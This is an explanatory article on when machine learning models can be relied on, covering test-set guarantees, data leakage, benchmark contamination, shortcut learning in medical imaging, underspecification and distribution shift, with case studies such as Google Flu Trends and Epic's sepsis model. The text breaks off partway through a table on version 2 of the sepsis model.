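# The unreliability record of machine learning models and when experts can rely on them

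## What it means for a model to be reliable and for an expert to rely on it

Machine learning builds computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a scan or a legal question, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models have often scored well in development and then failed in use, sometimes badly and in ways nobody foresaw. An attacker can also make some models err with changes to an input too small for a person to see. Yet at some tasks, models of the same kind now outperform the best human experts. A doctor, scientist or lawyer can't decide what to do with a model's output from these failures and successes alone. The decision depends largely on what testing can establish about the model, which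 in turn depends on how the model was built.

### How a model learns from examples

The most widespread form of machine learning is supervised learning. The university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) introduces it with a teacher who wants to predict which students will pass the final exam. The input is a student's grades on five home assignments, and the label, the thing to predict, is "pass" or "fail". The examples are last year's students, whose grades and results the teacher already knows. One simple method, K nearest neighbours, finds the K past students whose grades are most similar to the new student's and predicts the result that most of them got.

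Checking this model against the students it learned from would be useless. With K set to 1, each past student's nearest neighbour is that same student, so the model would get every one of them right even if home assignments had nothing to do with the exam. Large neural networks have the same weakness. Grote and colleagues note that a deep network trained on pure noise fits its training data very well and then fails on anything new. Developers therefore fit the model on a training set and measure it on a held-back test set. If they also have to choose between versions, such as different values of K, they use a separate validation set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

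A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, starts from the same idea. Its input is a stretch of text and its label is the next word or piece of a word, so any text supplies its own labels. Developers then refine the model on smaller amounts of better data. The main difference is in testing. The exam model has one task and a known kind of student, but a language model accepts any request a user can type, so there is no obvious population of cases from which to draw a test set. If its training text covered much of the internet, it is also hard to be sure that any test question is new to it. Grote and colleagues list both as unsolved problems for the standard way of evaluating models. An expert can reduce both problems by narrowing the use. If the task is to summarise discharge letters from one hospital, those letters are the population of cases, and any written after training ended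 cannot have been in the training text.

### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of a stated set of cases that a model gets right. Reliability is its tendency to give correct outputs across the cases and conditions in which people will use it. Robustness is how little its performance drops when inputs or conditions change in a stated way.

A model can be robust without being reliable, or reliable without being robust to every change. A model that outputs "healthy" for every scan is perfectly robust to blurred images but useless. A model that reads parcel labels in one warehouse, under fixed lighting, can be reliable there without being robust to dim light, because the lighting never dims. Robustness matters to reliability only for changes that will actually occur. Freiesleben and Grote, whose account Grote and colleagues summarise, include this in their definition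 of robustness, which requires specifying what may change, how much change is reasonable to expect in the context, and how much loss of accuracy is tolerable given the consequences of errors there.

Of the three, accuracy is the easiest to measure, and reliability is what the expert wants to know.

### Reliance and trust

Relying on an output means acting on it or believing it without independently confirming that it is correct. This does not require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that relying on something to happen only requires planning on the supposition that it will. A surgeon can schedule an operation based on a model's reading of a scan and still have doubts about the reading.

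Trust between people seems to involve more than reliance. Most philosophers think it requires some extra factor, but they disagree about whether that is goodwill, moral commitment or something else. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives a case of reliance without trust. A client knows that a tax advisor is slapdash but that the advisor's boss audits the work, so the client has good reason to rely on the tax return and no reason to trust the advisor. The usual test for the difference comes from Annette Baier, who wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but has not been betrayed. Later writers mostly kept betrayal and dropped the milder "let down", a change that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes and that makes the distinction between trust and reliance look sharper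 than it was in Baier's account. Some philosophers don't make the distinction. On what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is just to judge that the risk of relying on them is low.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the ongoing dispute over whether a model can properly be trusted in the fuller sense. One side holds that trust requires intentions or responsibility, which algorithms lack. The other loosens the concept of trust to cover AI. An expert deciding whether to use a model's output doesn't need to settle this, because both sides agree that reliance comes first and needs its own grounds.

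Pritchard thinks that a high success rate is not sufficient grounds for relying on something. A parachute that opens 99% of the time may still have a design flaw that brings it close to failing at every jump. Pritchard calls such an opening likely but "unsafe", meaning that it could easily have failed to happen. Pritchard argues that generative AI is in the same position, since it is mostly right but can easily fabricate an answer. The parachute example is doubtful support for this argument, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse a parachute even if it has no design flaw. But the argument does show that an overall success rate leaves out the conditions under which failures occur, which matter to experts. A jumper who knows that a parachute fails only when it was packed wet is much better off than one who knows only that it opens 99% of the time.

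### Different errors, different measures

Accuracy also counts every error equally, even though some may do much more harm than others. The ten patients below are invented. The model gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the clinic flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| Patient | Score | Has the disease | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.80 | no | yes |
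| D | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.55 | no | yes |
| F | 0.40 | no | no |
| G | 0.35 | yes | no |
| H | 0.25 | no | no |
| I | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | 0.05 | no | no |

The model is right about seven patients of ten, so its accuracy is 70%. The other measures split that figure up:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged: 4 of 6, or 67%.
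- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who are in fact ill: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B outrank all six healthy patients, D outranks five and G three, which makes 20 of 24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

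Doctors often need the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose the clinic screens 4,000 people, of whom 40 are ill, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The model flags 30 of the ill and 1,320 of the healthy, so only about 2% of flagged people have the disease. A program that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate on the same 4,000 people but would find none of the ill. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease (the property called calibration).

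The right threshold depends on the user. In Seldin's example, a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner has a fire alarm, and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. If a missed fire costs the whole house, and a call-out for a real fire counts as no loss, it pays to call whenever the chance of fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. The same score from the same model can therefore justify a call for the second house but not the first.

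### What a test score guarantees

Suppose that a model is finished and nobody will change it again. Testers draw N new cases, independently of one another, from the population in which people will use the model. Each case is then like one toss of a biased coin: the model gets it right with a fixed probability, which is its true accuracy. The measured accuracy is the share of tosses that came up right, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far that share can stray. The chance that measured accuracy misses true accuracy by d or more is at most

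2 · exp(−2Nd²),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With N = 1,000 cases and d = 0.05, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and 2 · exp(−5) is about 0.013. So there is at most a 1.3% chance that a test on 1,000 cases will be off by five percentage points or more. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee in just this way, by fixing the classifier first. Nothing in the argument concerns how the model works inside, so it covers a neural network that nobody understands as well as it covers a one-line rule.

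The 1.3% limit applies to the sampling procedure before any cases are drawn. Once they are drawn, the sample may simply be an unlucky one, as Grote and colleagues stress. The limit also depends heavily on sample size. With 100 cases and the same d, the formula gives 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. N counts only the cases used to calculate a particular measure. If 10 of the 1,000 patients in a test set are ill, the sensitivity figure rests on those 10 cases, and at 95% confidence the inequality places the true sensitivity only within about 43 percentage points of the measured figure.

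When errors are very rare, Hoeffding's inequality greatly overestimates how many answers testers need to check. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calculates the number needed to establish that a model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. It is roughly ten million using Hoeffding's inequality, but fewer than 10,000 using a sharper inequality. Even the smaller number is more than many experts could check by hand.

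All of this holds only if the test cases come from the population the model will be used on, are independent of one another, and were not used to build or choose the model.

The population condition is the easiest to break without noticing. If students are allowed to use a chatbot for homework for the first time this year, their grades no longer mean what last year's did, so testing a model on last year's students does not guarantee that it will be reliable for this year's.

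Cases are not independent when they come in groups, such as several scans from one patient. A thousand scans from fifty patients carry less information than scans from a thousand patients, and if the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, the score also overstates how well the model would do on new patients. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), a project on sea-floor depth data, first shuffled the data and split them at random, as is common, but then found that the cases were neither independent nor all from one distribution. Cross-validation has a related problem. Developers split the data into K parts, train K times with a different part left out each time, and average the K scores. Because the training sets overlap, the scores are not independent. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, warns that treating them as separate experiments can produce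 overconfident conclusions, especially in fields like brain imaging, where samples are small and patients vary.

A model's test score can be misleading if the same test set was used to choose the model. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer by a single trial shot, since with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. Twenty models that guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases will average 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 59%. For 20 models tested on the same 1,000 cases, the 1.3% limit on the chance of a misleading score grows to 27%, because any of the 20 scores might be the misleading one.

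Reusing a test set, the last of these breaches, has sometimes done less harm in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models which did better on a much-used old test set also did better on a fresh one, although their developers had had years to adapt to the old one. The title's explanation, that the models are similar, fits Seldin's archers, because models that make much the same mistakes do not get separate chances at a lucky shot. This gives some reassurance about reusing a test set, but none about the other two conditions. In many of the historical failures of machine learning, developers broke at least one of the three, by testing on cases unlike those the model later met or by letting information about the test cases slip into training.

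## Why high test scores misled: data leakage and shortcut learning

A model can score well on a test without having learned the task, and many known cases are due to data leakage or shortcuts. Data leakage occurs when the training or test data contain information that the model would not have in real use. A shortcut is a real pattern, such as the way one hospital marks its X-rays, that predicts the answer in the available data but not in other settings. Carefully separating training and test cases prevents many kinds of leakage, but it doesn't remove shortcuts, because the same pattern appears in both sets.

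### How information leaks into a test

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage and group them under three headings.

In the first type of leakage, test cases influence training. Some researchers never set any test cases aside. Others leave duplicates that end up in both the training and test sets, or use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose features before splitting it.

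The second heading covers features the model should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it, and a doctor who knows a patient takes those drugs doesn't need the prediction.

In the third type of leakage, the test cases come from a different population than the one the study makes claims about. A forecasting model may have been trained on data from after the events it is tested on. A study of tissue images used the same patients for training and testing, although its claim was about new patients. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

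Leakage is easy to cause by accident. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 10,000 blood markers that are pure noise, each equally likely to be "high" or "low" in any patient. By chance, about 13 of the markers will match the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. If the researcher picks those markers and only then splits the patients into a training set and a test set, the markers will match the diagnosis in about 85% of the test patients too. This is because the researcher used the test patients to select the markers, which will match only half the time in new patients.

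To find out how widespread such errors are, Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers in which researchers had reported them in their own fields. Their 2023 article lists 22 such papers from 17 fields, which together identify 294 affected studies. By its May 2024 update, the list on their Princeton project website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Rates differ a lot between reviews, with one review of legal research finding problems in 156 of 171 studies and one of neuroimaging finding them in 18 of 122.

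These counts don't measure how common leakage is in machine learning generally, because a review that found none would not be on the list. The figure of 648 affected studies is probably too low, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. An affected study may still have reached a true conclusion on bad evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan investigated how much leakage changes results in research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that had shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and they were the only four that contained leakage. Three had leakage because of how the researchers filled in missing values, and the fourth because it used proxies for the outcome as features. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than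 logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals.

The errors turned up only in the papers with the striking result, as one would expect if the errors had produced it. This suggests that readers should look hardest for leakage where a model beats older methods by a wide margin. Another weakness in this literature was that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One had a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and its AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

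### Test questions seen in training

Language models have their own form of leakage, called benchmark contamination, in which their training text includes questions from a standard test set, known as a benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, is a well-documented case. Each of its 500 problems describes a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests that it cannot see. Developers used the score as a standard measure of progress for a year and a half. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting the score, and it advised other developers to do the same.

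One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original human repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the problem statement never mentioned.

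Together, these faults can let a model pass through memory rather than skill. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a parameter of that name had been added to the software around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the project's later history would have had no way to guess the name.

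OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. Its evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the models had seen some of the problems and that some of the tests could hardly be passed without having seen them. OpenAI doesn't say how many points this added to any model's score. Someone choosing a model still can't use the score to predict how the model will do on a new program, because it mixes skill and memory in unknown proportions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

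### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The two most popular stories about shortcuts are poor evidence that shortcuts occur. One is about a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made that classifier bad on purpose in 2016 to test whether explanations help people spot a bad model. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then asked 27 students who had studied machine learning whether they trusted the model. Ten did at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions.

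The other story is probably a legend. In it, an army trains a neural network to detect tanks in photographs and discovers that the network has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many published versions and found that they disagree about basic details and that none leads back to a first-hand account.

Chest X-rays provide much better evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

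The higher figure came largely from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals' images. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data but only 20% of the images without it. Zech and colleagues calculated that a program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining them, would score 0.861. When they tested their network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital no longer helped, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

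Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some of the clues were visible, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

To check whether the networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had a pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

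| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals where it was trained, and it did no better in Indiana. The imbalance may have made it worse there. This is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true value behind the measured 0.641 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. The study also doesn't show that models always fail at a new hospital, since networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did slightly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, but by margins small enough to be chance.

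A model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Kapoor and Narayanan count this study as a case of leakage, arguing that a test at one hospital is not a fair sample for a claim about others. It is more useful to distinguish leakage from shortcut learning. One way is to consider the model's next patient at the same hospital, before diagnosis. The fault was leakage if the telltale information is missing for that patient, and a shortcut if the information is present and still predictive but would not be at another hospital.

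By this rule, some well-known shortcuts are leakage. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains as one example, because a model can learn to recognise a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. In its experiments on two large X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. A patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung has no drain yet, so such a model could fail even in the hospital that supplied its data.

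### COVID-19 models with both faults

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 in chest images. Because the disease was new, they had few images of patients with it, and they often took those from one source and images of people without it from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what models learn from such data. The study came out as a preprint in October 2020 and in a journal in 2021.

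DeGrave and colleagues first copied the usual approach, combining 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 images from NIH taken before the pandemic. The model had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in a different region. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about half its advantage over guessing. They then trained on that second collection, in which the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region and seemed more alike. The drop was even larger, from 0.995 to 0.70.

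A drop like this could have other causes, such as milder disease in the second collection. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the images so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the drop remained, as it did when they used simpler models. They then replaced the left-or-right marker on one COVID-19 image with a marker from an image without COVID-19, and the model's odds for the disease fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

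The model may still have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make images without COVID-19 look like images with it. This network changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. The researchers also warn that a good score at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcut learning. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, for example, a model could score better at both by recognising a patient's sex.

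Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the literature on COVID-19 imaging models up to October 2020. They found 319 relevant papers, excluded those whose methods were too poorly documented to repeat, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

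Both faults were common. Leakage came from what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other public datasets and released under a new name. Researchers who combined several of these could train and test on the same images without knowing it. One team reported testing its model on outside data, but that data included both of the datasets used for training.

The most common shortcut was age. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia cases in children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could do well on these data by distinguishing children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues blotted out the lungs. Models could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and nearly 1.

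Proper outside testing would have caught many of these problems, but only 12 of the 61 papers included any. The extent of the resulting harm is less clear. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave's team worked, reported that at least one such model had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had a laboratory test for the disease.

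### When the test cannot choose between models

In the cases so far, a shortcut or leak raised the flawed model's test score. A model can also go wrong when several rules score equally well on the test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training.

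Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which each infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

Early case counts show only this difference. If infections are growing by 10% a day, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 fit equally well. In the first case, each infected person initially infects 1.2 others (β × D), and about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, each infects 3 others and the peak is about 30%. More early case counts would not help a forecaster choose between them. That requires a different kind of evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

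Neural networks have millions of unknowns, which allows far more ties. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify photographs with the same data and procedure, changing only the random starting point. On the standard test, all 50 were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran a stress test, which uses inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour, in this case heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. Average accuracy was 20%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A network's score on the standard test gave little indication of its score on the pixelated photographs.

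The same thing happened with medical models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for a random starting point, performed similarly on the camera types in their training data. Their performance varied more on a camera type that was not in that data, and on those images two of the networks differed markedly in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, and their small differences there were almost unrelated to their performance on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

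Most of the accuracy loss in the photograph experiments, however, came from weaknesses that all 50 networks shared, not from underspecification. All of them fell from about 76% to near 20% on pixelated images. On another stress test, which showed everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they averaged 26% and differed by only a fraction of a point, so a developer would have gained very little by picking the best one. But changing the random start produces only a few of the models that could tie on the original test, so these experiments probably understate how much equally good models can differ.

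Two products with the same published accuracy may perform differently on a hospital's own patients and equipment. A hospital choosing between them can learn which works better there only by testing both.

### Medical questions with information removed or changed

Researchers can also stress-test language models that do well on medical exams. If a model reaches its answers by medical reasoning, its score should drop when information the reasoning needs is removed, but not when the questions are reworded without changing their medical content.

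In 2025, Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct answer. All six models they tested scored lower, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to about 38 points for Llama 3.3. The models may have partly relied on recognising familiar answers. But the new questions may also be harder, since answering them means ruling out every other option, and without doctors' scores on both versions it is difficult to say how much of the drop that explains.

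The same year, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the pictures from image-based diagnostic puzzles published by a medical journal. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81% to about 68%. Some of the remaining success was legitimate, because the text of a case often contains enough information to make the diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore also looked at 175 questions that could not be answered without the picture. GPT-5 still answered more than a third of them correctly without it, compared with the fifth expected from guessing. Its training data may have included the published puzzles, which would be contamination, or the wording of the options may have contained clues to the answer, which would be a shortcut. Repeating the test with puzzles written after its training ended would help to distinguish these explanations.

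## Why models fail when conditions change

A model can pass a fair test, with no leakage or shortcuts, and still do badly a year later or in another hospital. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the cases the model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Conditions can change independently of the model or because people use it.

### What can change

Let x stand for a model's input and y for the outcome it predicts. The probability of meeting a case with that input and that outcome is

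P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) is how common the input is and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is given the input.

If only P(x) changes, the mix of cases is different, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of patients under 60 correctly and 80% of older patients. Its accuracy is 92% in a clinic where four in five patients are under 60, but 83% in a clinic where only one in five is, even though the model and the disease are the same.

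If P(y | x) changes, the same input has a different correct answer, as with the teacher's homework grades once students could use chatbots. This kind of shift is often more dangerous because the inputs can look ordinary even though the rule the model learned is now wrong.

The third possibility, called performativity, is that people act on the model's predictions and so change what happens next, which can make the model seem worse or better than it is. For example, a doctor who receives an infection alert may give antibiotics early. If the treatment prevents the illness, a correct alert will look like a false alarm. But if the hospital's records count patients as ill partly because a doctor ordered antibiotics, a false alarm can look correct.

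### Google Flu Trends

The best-known example of a changed link between input and outcome is Google Flu Trends. From 2008, Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles the same figure from doctors' reports, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers went through about 50 million search terms and picked 45 whose past frequency closely matched the CDC's figures. They had only 1,152 figures to match, so some terms were likely to fit by luck or because they also peak in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example, by hand.

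Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, an essay defending the service, reports a correlation of only 0.29 between the service's estimates and the official figures that summer. The essay suggests that the model's search terms followed the seasons, which would explain why it missed a wave outside the usual flu season. After Google updated the model, the correlation rose to 0.95.

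The larger failure came in the winter of 2012–13. For the week of 13 January, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the CDC's was 4.52%, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*. Google blamed news coverage, which can lead healthy people to search for flu. But the estimates had also been too high the winter before. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the service's main critics, attributes the errors at least partly to changes in Google's own search engine. In 2011 Google started suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Outsiders could not determine whether this had happened, because Google never published its list of search terms. Google closed the service on 20 August 2015, according to *Algorithmic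 futures*.

Many commentators took the errors of Google Flu Trends as proof that large datasets can't replace careful measurement. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think this verdict was too harsh. The CDC revises its first figure for each week as late reports arrive, and critics had compared Google's estimates with the final figures, which nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman compared both Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures with the final ones. Even by this fairer comparison, Google's average squared error was more than 30 times the CDC's in 2012–13, its worst season, and about 2.5 times the CDC's across the other seasons.

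Kandula and Shaman also reduced the errors with a simple model that adjusted each new Google estimate using the CDC's and Google's figures for the preceding weeks. This cut the squared error by 44% across four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. The search data was still useful, provided that someone kept checking it against doctors' reports. How much the data adds to a good forecast is less certain. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* notes that in the second year of the CDC's forecasting challenge, the two best of seven models used no internet data.

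### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

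Researchers at the University of Michigan then did an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. Their study, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%.

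| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis. The main reason is that there were 14 times as many hospitalisations without sepsis as with it, so a false alarm rate of 17% produced far more false alerts than there were sepsis cases. Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis, only 29% of its alerts would have been right at the same false alarm rate. The model was of some use, since the nearly 7,000 hospitalisations it flagged included 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

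The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 may partly reflect how sepsis was defined and timed, not just distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave this explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

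*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) includes two other results that support this explanation. One independent study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Another found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors who already suspected it. But the studies took place in different hospitals, so they don't show exactly how much of the gap the definition explains.

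A comparison of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence of distribution shift. The Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across them. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. It suggests that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. If so, the main problem was a changed mix of inputs, and a hospital with many complicated cases could have predicted it.

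*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65. For the sepsis model and two other tools, Epic's reported range was entirely above the pooled estimate's range. A tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate performed almost as well in the outside studies as in Epic's own tests, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80. Results for every tool varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

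Epic replied, in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had largely covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. That is a fair point about the current model, but in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

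### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

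| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 20% |

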